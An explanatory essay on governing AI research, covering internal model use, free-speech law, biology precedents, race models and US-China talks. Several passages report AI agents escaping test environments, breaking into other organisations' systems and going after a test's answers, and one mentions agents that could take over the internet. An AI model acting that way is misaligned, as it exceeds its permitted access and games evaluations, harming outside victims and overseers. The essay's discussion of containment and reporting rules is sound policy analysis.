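Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to guide or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, said AI's help in building newer models was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits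 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

These findings measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. An agent can complete twice as many small tasks without doubling the pace of the whole laboratory if people still have to choose the experiments or wait for chips. None of the three companies has shown that AI can run the whole research cycle by itself. But models have clearly improved since late 2025, when Pistillo cited a METR finding that the best ones succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. The exact size of that improvement is uncertain.

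The pace of AI progress matters for any rule that starts at release, because companies use their best models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. If a company now makes progress twice as fast and keeps a model to itself for the same six months, it will make what used to be a year's progress before the rule applies. A summary every three months, as in California, would cover what used to be six months' progress.

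A company might also never release its best research model, and sell only weaker models built with that model's help. The regulator would then examine the products but not the model that helped produce them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. It also calls for developers to report how they use a model in developing others. But if the Act does not cover models used internally, the code does not require anyone to test them for this ability before release.

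Faster research is not a harm in itself, and it could speed up safety work too. But it weakens the argument that regulators can wait for a product and still have time to respond.

### The case for leaving tests alone

Opponents of rules on research can fairly point out how little damage the tests did. Nobody has reported a death or an injury. The worst of Anthropic's incidents exposed a few hundred rows of data, fewer than in many ordinary data breaches. OpenAI's was more serious because its agents got into the systems of a platform that many other developers use, but the platform's own defences stopped them. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation and did not call for limits on testing. He argued that AI safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

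The size of the harm, however, depends partly on luck. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and the systems they reached happened to belong to technology companies rather than, for example, a hospital. Even an incident that does little damage can show that the barriers do not work.

A second objection is that the law already deals with people who break into computers. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act takes away a victim's existing rights. The RAISE Act expressly adds its duties to those under other law. In a press release on the California State Senate website, SB 53's author says only that the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI.

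Criminal law is a poor fit because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission, and neither company intended its models to attack the actual victims. A negligence claim is more promising. A court would ask whether the company took reasonable care, and Anthropic has already listed precautions that might have prevented its incidents, such as checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the test.

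For harm on this scale, liability may be enough once a victim knows whom to sue. But at least two of the organisations that Claude broke into didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic only checked because OpenAI had made its own incident public. A duty to report escapes would therefore make liability more effective.

The best objection to regulating systems before release is that it could hinder safety research. Anthropic explains that it tests a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". It also turns off some safeguards so that the tests measure the model and not the safeguards. A company that had to prove a model was safe before testing it could never start. If regulation made these tests slow or legally risky, the result might be fewer tests and more dangerous models on sale.

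Academics have a similar worry. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the AI Act already covers more research than scientists realise, and that its paperwork could hinder their work. New York's RAISE Act addresses this by exempting accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption adds little risk at present, since few if any universities can afford to train a model large enough for the RAISE Act to cover.

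These are good reasons not to treat every test like a product launch, but they are not reasons to reject narrower rules on how companies run dangerous tests. A car maker can crash prototypes on a closed track without approval to sell them. Lawmakers could similarly require companies to check that a test environment is sealed, monitor agents while they are in it, and report any escape within days, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are already strengthening their containment and monitoring, so the extra cost to them should be modest.

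Containment would do nothing about AI agents that speed up a company's research, because they are working where the company wants them. To oversee that research, officials need regular information about how the company uses its best models internally. SB 53 provides a little of this information, but only in summaries that the company writes itself.

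## Whether governments may restrict research, and how earlier restrictions fared

A rule requiring companies to seal their test environments would be fairly easy to defend in court, much like a rule on laboratory ventilation. Research bans, licensing requirements and secrecy rules are harder to defend, especially in the United States, where the First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

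A government that wanted to contain the three university researchers' cheaper way to train language models could ban them from training the larger model, from releasing the code or the finished model, or from publishing the paper. The ban on publishing would do most to contain the method, but it is also the one an American court would be most likely to strike down.

### Papers, code, weights and training runs

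*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for training and releasing models, and a system for classifying AI research as secret. Mark and Scher favour strict controls, and Scher helped draft the MIRI treaty, so their doubts about classification deserve particular attention.

A ban on the university paper would be a "prior restraint", which stops people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to prove that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply this test if the government tries to enforce a classification system for AI research, and they find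 no clear precedent for treating a speculative risk, even of extinction, as enough. The government would almost certainly fail the test with the university paper, because making it cheaper for someone else to train a model that might later prove dangerous is neither direct nor immediate damage.

The law on code is less clear. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training code, because engineers write it, read it and teach it to each other, but probably does not protect a model's weights, which nobody reads. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. An essay on the legal website Lawfare argues instead that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they are made from human expression and imitate it. No court has settled the question.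 Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises legislators to build free-speech safeguards into any licensing scheme for weights regardless.

A ban on building a model would also prevent people from reading its answers, so it matters whether those answers count as speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* uses the example of a ChatGPT answer that ranks Paul McCartney above the other Beatles. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI holds that opinion, so it is hard to say whose speech it is. The law professor Salib would give such outputs weaker protection, like that given to loudspeakers. Bartholdi (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, replies that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source.

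Bartholdi also argues that training involves protected choices, because a developer selects the data, the model's objectives and its guardrails, much as an editor selects articles. This argument is strong against a law telling developers which opinions a model may express, but much weaker against a limit on training compute, which applies whatever the model learns. Similarly, newspapers need building permits for new printing plants, as other businesses do. But in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers, so a licence required only of language model makers would run some risk of being struck down too.

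A rule that restricts speech regardless of content generally has to serve only an important government interest, but a rule aimed at particular content must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling one. A rule requiring tests for bioweapon instructions might be either kind. Mark and Scher think the government could win even under the stricter standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that any attack was imminent. They expect judges to find the danger of biological weapons more convincing than the danger of losing control of AI. Courts have also upheld restrictions on software for simulating nuclear reactions and on code for printing guns.

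*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes a case before a federal appeals court about a state law that fines companies up to $500,000 each time they let someone use a tool to create fake nude images. The ruling may soon clarify when an AI company is liable for harm it did not intend, though the case concerns a product, not research.

### The encryption case

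In the 1990s the American government controlled the export of encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence for the code, his paper about it and a version of the instructions in English. He sued in 1995.

Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought export would conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but no deadline applied once they had referred an application to the President. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Posting code on the internet generally counted as exporting it. Exporting code on a floppy disk also required a licence, although exporting the same code in a printed book did not.

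In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differed from a recipe or a blueprint because it could control a computer directly. The majority answered that people also write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. The dissenting judge thought code was more like a machine part, since most people who want encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

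The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software was speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. Mark and Scher compare a model's weights to object code and write that the court refused to protect it. The comparison may be a good one, but the court left open whether object code is protected. The judges distinguished controlling encryption products from stopping the flow of scientific ideas, which they thought would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment". A ban on the university paper would stop the flow of scientific ideas.

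According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later in 1999 so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and Bernstein's remaining claims failed in 2003 because he lacked standing to sue. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also consider what the code does.

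Bernstein won in 1999 largely because the licensing scheme was badly designed, and Congress could write one without the same faults. Since a 1965 case on film censorship, courts have expected a body that licenses speech to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge, and the body generally has to justify a refusal. The review board that Yampolskiy and Fox proposed had no appeal process and would need one before it could safely stop anyone from publishing.

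### The hydrogen bomb case

The government has won a case of this kind once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design himself, without access to secret documents. But the Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design of atomic weapons, whoever produces it, so lawyers call such information "born secret".

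In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin stopped a magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. His main argument was the "disparity of risk": a mistaken ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom but could later be corrected, while a mistaken ruling against the government might contribute to nuclear war.

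People who fear superintelligence can make the same argument about a paper on AI. But Judge Warren had much better evidence than they could offer today. Hydrogen bombs had existed for 26 years, and Hans Bethe, a leading physicist, swore that the article contained ideas that were not public. Congress had also passed a law on this kind of information, and the judge called that law the most vital difference from the Pentagon Papers case. There is no such law for AI. If a judge needed only to imagine a sufficiently terrible outcome, the government could suppress research on almost any powerful technology.

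The magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the order because the three key concepts were already public, but the judge refused. Then other newspapers printed the secret information and the government gave up, as MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The order had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No higher court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

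The secret came out even though few people understood the subject and nobody could use the information without a large industry. A paper on training methods would be much harder to contain, since thousands of people could understand it and many of them could try the methods on rented chips the same day.

### What a licensing agency would need

A federal agency that licensed models would also have to satisfy administrative law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the necessary power. Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to secure supplies for national defence. Nobody challenged the order in court before Trump rescinded it. The Act would be a risky basis for stopping a company from releasing a model.

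Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Licensing AI would surely be such a question, because private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. Congress would therefore have to pass a new law, and its wording would matter more than it once did because courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law ("Chevron deference").

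Under the Chevron doctrine, which dated from 1984, courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law as long as it was reasonable. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) gives the example of a law that let the Department of Energy set standards for "small electric motors". Manufacturers complained that a motor of up to three horsepower was not small, but the court sided with the department because it thought the word was ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. They still consider the agency's view, but only as far as it persuades them.

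If Congress told an agency to license "frontier models" without defining the term, a company could now ask a judge to define it. LawAI suggests that the law expressly give the agency discretion to define the term. The judge would then decide only whether the agency had stayed within that discretion.

Administrative law encourages Congress to give the agency broad discretion in plain words, but the judges in Bernstein's case objected on free-speech grounds to officials having almost unlimited discretion over scientific expression. A well-drafted law could address both concerns by letting the agency decide which models need a licence while listing the specific grounds on which it may refuse one. "Danger to the public interest" would be too vague to be one of those grounds if the licence covered publication.

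Rulemaking is also slow. For a major rule, the White House can take up to 90 days to review a draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take about eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. Collecting the same information from ten or more companies requires separate approval, which can take about as long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other, so a safety test could be out of date before it became law.

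Congress can exempt an agency from most of these steps, and Mark and Scher urge it to do so. Agencies can also skip public comment for "good cause", as aviation officials did when they changed the rules on revoking pilots' licences after the September 2001 attacks. But an agency must still give reasons that fit the evidence, or a court can strike the rule down as arbitrary. Public comments also help an agency find its mistakes, which are likely in a field where experts disagree about how to test a model. A sensible compromise would let the agency update its tests quickly but make each emergency change expire unless the agency then consults the public.

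These limits apply to federal agencies and not to state laws such as California's SB 53, but the First Amendment also binds the states.

### Freedom of the sciences in Europe

Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights provides that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and that academic freedom "shall be respected". In practice this leaves governments more room than the American rule does, though it sounds stronger. Article 52 allows limits on Charter rights if they are set out in law, respect the essence of the right, and are a necessary and proportionate way to serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and the member states when they apply EU law.

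A European court would therefore ask whether a milder measure would have worked, without starting from a strong presumption against the restriction. It would probably uphold a duty to register large training runs, but a ban on publishing better training methods would be much harder to justify, especially if it applied to universities. European courts do not always demand proof of harm, however. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, even though the German constitution protects research and the long-term risks were uncertain.

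In 2012 the Dutch government also required Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, to get an export licence before sending a journal his paper on making bird flu spread between mammals. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside on procedural grounds.

The Charter does not apply in the United Kingdom. British courts can declare that an Act of Parliament violates human rights, but they cannot strike it down, so a law like Alex Sobel's bill would stay in force unless Parliament changed it.

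### Recombinant DNA

Even a lawful restriction can fail. The best evidence of how restrictions on research work out comes from biology. In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after colleagues warned that the bacteria might spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments.

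As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the voluntary moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on these ideas. The guidelines banned six kinds of experiment, including work with the genes for deadly toxins. They set four levels of laboratory containment for the rest, and also required the riskier experiments to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

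NIH enforced the guidelines through its grants, and each university set up a committee to check its own laboratories. This was usually enough. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and started again. Companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would. Congress considered several bills to cover everyone but passed none. But Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier experiments for several months and then made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city.

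Further research suggested that the dangers were smaller than people had feared, and NIH began to relax the rules within three years. By the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Nobody has traced an outbreak of disease to this work, and human insulin made by bacteria went on sale in 1982.

Asilomar is a limited precedent for AI, though it is often cited as a model. Scientists already had suitable precautions because laboratories knew how to contain germs. The participants also chose not to address deliberate misuse, which is one of the main worries about AI. Still, the episode shows that a research community can pause for a few months without losing a technology, and that regulators can remove strict rules when the evidence changes.

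### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research alters a germ to give it new abilities, such as spreading more easily. Scientists do it partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In 2011 Fouchier's team and another in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year.

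In October 2014, after government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous in mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later allowed to continue. It ended in December 2017, when a new framework required a government panel to review the riskiest proposals before they were funded.

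The panel reviewed only a few proposals in its first years, partly because the funding agencies decided which ones to send. NIH had concluded, for example, that the bat coronavirus experiments it helped to fund in Wuhan did not meet the definition. Critics thought the definition was too narrow, while many virologists feared that a broader one would delay routine work on vaccines.

A broader policy from the Biden administration was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, a deadline they missed. The order also called for a plan to oversee research that receives no federal funding, which the earlier policies had largely not covered.

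After more than a decade, the United States had changed its rules several times without a lasting agreement on which experiments they should cover. The pauses delayed some research, but nobody can show whether they prevented an accident. This is a discouraging precedent for AI review boards, because the university researchers cannot know what other people will train with their method, while virologists know which germ they are working on.

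### Human reproductive cloning

Restrictions on human cloning have the clearest record of success. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks, and in 1998 the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights body, opened a treaty against it for signature. The EU Charter, which protects freedom of research, also bans reproductive human cloning.

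The British government had assumed that its law on embryos already covered cloning. In November 2001 a judge ruled that it did not, because the law defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation and cloning does not involve fertilisation. Parliament passed a new ban within three weeks, with up to ten years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a woman. Higher courts later decided that the old law had covered cloning after all. Legislators who define AI by today's methods could have the same problem.

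The United States has never passed a federal ban on cloning a baby, although almost nobody in Congress wanted to allow it. The House of Representatives voted for one in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for medical research. Several states passed their own bans. The same dispute led the United Nations to adopt a non-binding declaration in 2005 instead of a proposed treaty.

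No birth of a cloned human has yet been confirmed. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect announced one but produced no evidence. The bans are part of the reason, but there was little pressure to break them. Cloning often kills or injures the animals involved, few people want a cloned child, and infertile couples have better options. Related research continued. Scientists in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and a team in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

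### How AI research compares

| | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | Gain-of-function research | Human cloning | Research on general AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Mostly universities with public grants | A small number of specialised laboratories | Very few people | A few companies for the largest models, and thousands of people for new methods |
| Equipment | Ordinary laboratory equipment | High-containment laboratories for the riskiest work | Ordinary fertility equipment | Huge data centres for large models, a few chips for small tests |
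| Commercial stakes | Small, but about to grow | Small | Small | Enormous |
| Agreement among scientists | Broad agreement on a short pause | Deep division | Almost all opposed | Deep division |

A letter from Berg could reach most of the people who mattered in gene splicing. None of the leading AI companies paused when an open letter asked them to in 2023. Few companies can train the largest models, so a regulator could monitor them all. But the search for better AI methods involves far more people than gene splicing did in 1975, and many of them do not depend on public grants.

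Large AI training runs are easier to find than any of the biological work was, because they need data centres. But small experiments with new methods are at least as hard to find as a cloning attempt in a fertility clinic, and may be harder, because a successful cloning attempt eventually produces a baby.

None of the restrictions on biological research had to hold back a large established industry. Genentech, the first major company built on recombinant DNA, was founded two months before the NIH issued its guidelines, and the industry grew as the NIH relaxed them. AI companies already earn a great deal from general-purpose models, so they have far more reason to fight a restriction in court or in Congress. The cloning bans are therefore weak evidence that a ban on superintelligence would hold.

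Scientists agreed about cloning because the harm to a cloned child was obvious and the act was easy to describe. AI researchers disagree about whether superintelligence is possible and how dangerous it would be. They might agree more easily on a narrower limit, such as one on fully automated AI research, which even Narayanan considers a promising target for restriction.

The most useful practice to copy from biology is matching precautions to the risk of each experiment and revising them as evidence comes in. A company could test a weak model under light controls and a strong hacking agent in a sealed system, as biologists use stricter laboratories for deadlier germs. But regulators should not expect the rules to loosen as quickly as after Asilomar. The bacteria in those experiments stayed much the same while scientists learned that they were fairly safe, but each new AI model can do things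 the last one could not.

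## What limits on general AI would cost, and whether rivals would keep to them

Limits on general AI could mean giving up far more than the cloning bans did, because few people wanted human cloning but many want what general AI might provide, such as cures for diseases. The limits might also achieve little if other countries kept developing it.

### Could narrow AI supply the benefits?

AlphaFold is the best example for people who think narrow AI is enough. Working out the shape of a single protein used to take a laboratory months or years, and biologists had determined fewer than 200,000 shapes in half a century. In 2022 Google DeepMind published AlphaFold's predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

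Narrow AI has also helped patients. In the MASAI trial in Sweden, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with the help of an AI tool. Screening with the tool found 29 per cent more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. Two specialised Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but took up to three days on some. A version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five of the 2025 problems within the normal time limit. By July 2026 Anthropic's general model Fable had helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

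General models also do well at medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested MAI-DxO, which uses general language models to work through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases it was right 83 per cent of the time, against 36 per cent for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it was right 80 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for the physicians. The cases were simulated, so these results are weaker evidence of benefit to patients than the Swedish trial.

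These results show that a narrow tool can be very useful when the problem suits it. AlphaFold was built to answer one question, with well over 100,000 solved examples to train on and a clear way to score its answers. A doctor whose patient has an unexplained fever has none of these advantages. Some benefits of general AI may therefore have no narrow substitute.

But the results cannot show how much narrow AI would have achieved with the money and talent that went into general models. They are also weak evidence of what people would lose under a limit on future models, because many of the benefits come from existing models. The MIRI draft treaty, for example, would leave those in use. People would lose whatever better models would have added, including improvements to specialised products such as MAI-DxO that rely on general models.

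### The price of a delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, even a short delay in developing AI would lead to many deaths.

A rough calculation shows how large a risk would justify that cost. Imagine that better AI would save 10 million lives a year, and that a limit would delay it by one year. There are about 8 billion people alive, so the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

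10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00125, or 0.125 percentage points.

A two-year delay would need to reduce it by twice as much. If narrow AI could supply half of the cures anyway, the required reduction would halve. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept an even smaller reduction.

The calculation depends on how much a limit reduces the risk, not on how large the risk is. A limit that stopped only the most careful companies might not reduce the risk at all.

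### McGinnis's case for funding safe research

McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, argued that governments should pay for safe AI research because they could not stop the dangerous kind. Computing power gives armies an advantage, so if the United States gave up AI, hostile countries would have more reason to develop it. A worldwide ban would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament and would be harder to inspect, since there are only a few ways to build a nuclear bomb but many possible routes to general AI.

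He was equally doubtful about a proposal by Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, that scientists swear an oath not to do dangerous AI research. Many would refuse because they did not share Joy's fears. Governments would press others to break the oath, and companies would pay them to. Even a sincere scientist would struggle to keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter most.

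McGinnis wanted panels of computer scientists and cognitive scientists to award grants to projects that advanced AI and included safeguards, much as the NIH funds medical research. He preferred grants to a prize because nobody could define safe general AI clearly enough to pick a winner. The programme would start small and grow if it worked. If safe AI stayed ahead, it could help people defend themselves against unsafe AI.

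McGinnis's points about military rivalry and the oath are still strong. His point about inspection is weaker for the largest models, which now need huge data centres. The grants would be worthwhile, but they would not slow a company that can pay for its own research. McGinnis also expected that an AI indifferent to human welfare would be fairly easy to correct by programming it to consider human values. The behaviour of OpenAI's escaped agents suggests that this is harder than he thought.

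### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how rivalry affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

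A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high *µ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1 both start with a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams cut safety.

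They stop when the gain from a further cut, *se*/*µ*, equals the cost, 1/*n*. This gives

*s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 1/(1 × 2) = 0.5.

This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to complete safety.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for different races:

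| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The race is safer when teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that doesn't need to cut corners.

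The most surprising finding is that teams' knowledge of their capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster, while a leader that is at least 1 ahead takes every precaution.

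This is a problem for proposals that would make companies disclose their progress. But inspectors could check a company's precautions without publishing how capable its models are. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need for an agreement.

### What the result depends on

The percentages are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the assumption that whoever builds the first powerful AI wins the whole race. In practice, companies release new models every few months, and the ones that fall behind still have customers. A company that expects to stay in business after falling behind has less reason to take risks to be first.

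The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down. This is often realistic. OpenAI's research, for example, slowed somewhat after it tightened its controls in July. But some precautions help a company compete, because a business is unlikely to buy an agent that might attack its computers. Finally, the model has no regulator and no way for teams to make a binding promise. It is therefore a good explanation of why voluntary restraint might fail, but not evidence that law would fail too.

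### A race in which everyone pays

Economists often study research races as "all-pay contests", in which every team pays for its research but only the winner gets the prize. This approach helps explain how many teams compete, which Armstrong and colleagues take as given.

In one such model, a team that invests *x* while its rivals invest *y* wins with probability *ax*/(*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* is the difficulty of the research. The prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs *k*. If teams want the highest chance of winning without expecting a loss, only the team with the largest value of *a*/*k* − *b* takes part, and it invests that amount.

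For example, an American team and a Chinese team both have *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 2, but a unit of research costs the American team 0.1 and the Chinese team 0.16. The American team's value is 0.8/0.1 − 2 = 6, and the Chinese team's is 0.8/0.16 − 2 = 3. The American team invests 6, the Chinese team stays out, and the chance that anyone builds general AI is 60 per cent.

One policy that follows from this model is to tax the winner more if its AI is less safe. Governments could also buy AI with safeguards built in, reward useful results short of general AI, and change patent law so that whoever builds general AI cannot patent everything the AI invents.

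A country that taxes only its own team risks losing its lead to a rival. If the United States took half of the prize, the American team's value would fall to 0.4/0.1 − 2 = 2. That is below 3, so the American team would drop out and the Chinese team would enter. A tax below 37.5 per cent would reduce the American team's investment but keep it ahead. In this model, a leading country can therefore impose some restraint on its own team without losing its lead.

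The tax also requires officials to measure how safe an AI is, and they could hardly collect it after a catastrophe. The drawback of rewards for lesser results is that they encourage investment and so make general AI more likely.

The model correctly predicts that few teams can compete seriously. But it also predicts that only the strongest team will compete unless several are equally matched, and today several unequal companies are competing. One likely reason is that second place is still profitable.

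### How far China trails

The size of the American lead matters in both models, and it depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Although this compares two sites rather than two countries, the gap is very large.

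The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the leading American ones by only months. Chinese companies can learn from published research and train their models on the outputs of American ones, so they need less computing power to catch up than the leaders needed to get there. Moving ahead would be harder, since there would be nobody to copy. An American pause might therefore end the United States' lead quickly without giving China a large one.

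Anthropic argues that democracies could have a commanding lead by 2028 if the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese laboratories from copying its models. Otherwise, Anthropic thinks China could be close to the frontier. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

### Trump, Xi and the AI dialogue

At the United Nations in September 2026, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports. A few days later in Washington, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Xi said the technology must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it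 threatens humanity. In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

The incident channel could help prevent a crisis, even though it sets no limits. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, officials in Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. IFP, an American think tank, wants the two governments to also use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. This has some support within the industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

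### Amodei's plan to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He was worried that AI was speeding up AI research, and that agents more capable than the ones OpenAI lost track of could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

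His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access its employees have, to check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

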